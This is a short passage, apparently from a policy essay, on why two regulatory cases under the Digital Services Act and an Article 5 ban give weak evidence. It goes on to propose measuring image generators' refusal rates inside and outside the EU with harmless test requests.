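Two cases cannot show how often either happens, and both became known because something went wrong. If the Digital Services Act had led a platform to cancel ten dangerous features, or Article 5 had led ten start-ups to drop a product, hardly anyone outside those companies would know. The cases also do not allow a fair comparison between lists and duties, because no two similar places faced the same harm, one with only a list and the other with only a duty.

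Researchers could use the new ban to collect better evidence. Every month, they could send the same harmless test requests to image generators from inside and outside the EU, using donated photographs of consenting adults. If refusals rose only in the EU after December 2026, the ban would be a likely reason. If they rose everywhere, providers might have changed their systems worldwide because of the ban or for some other reason, and the researchers would need the providers' internal records to tell which.
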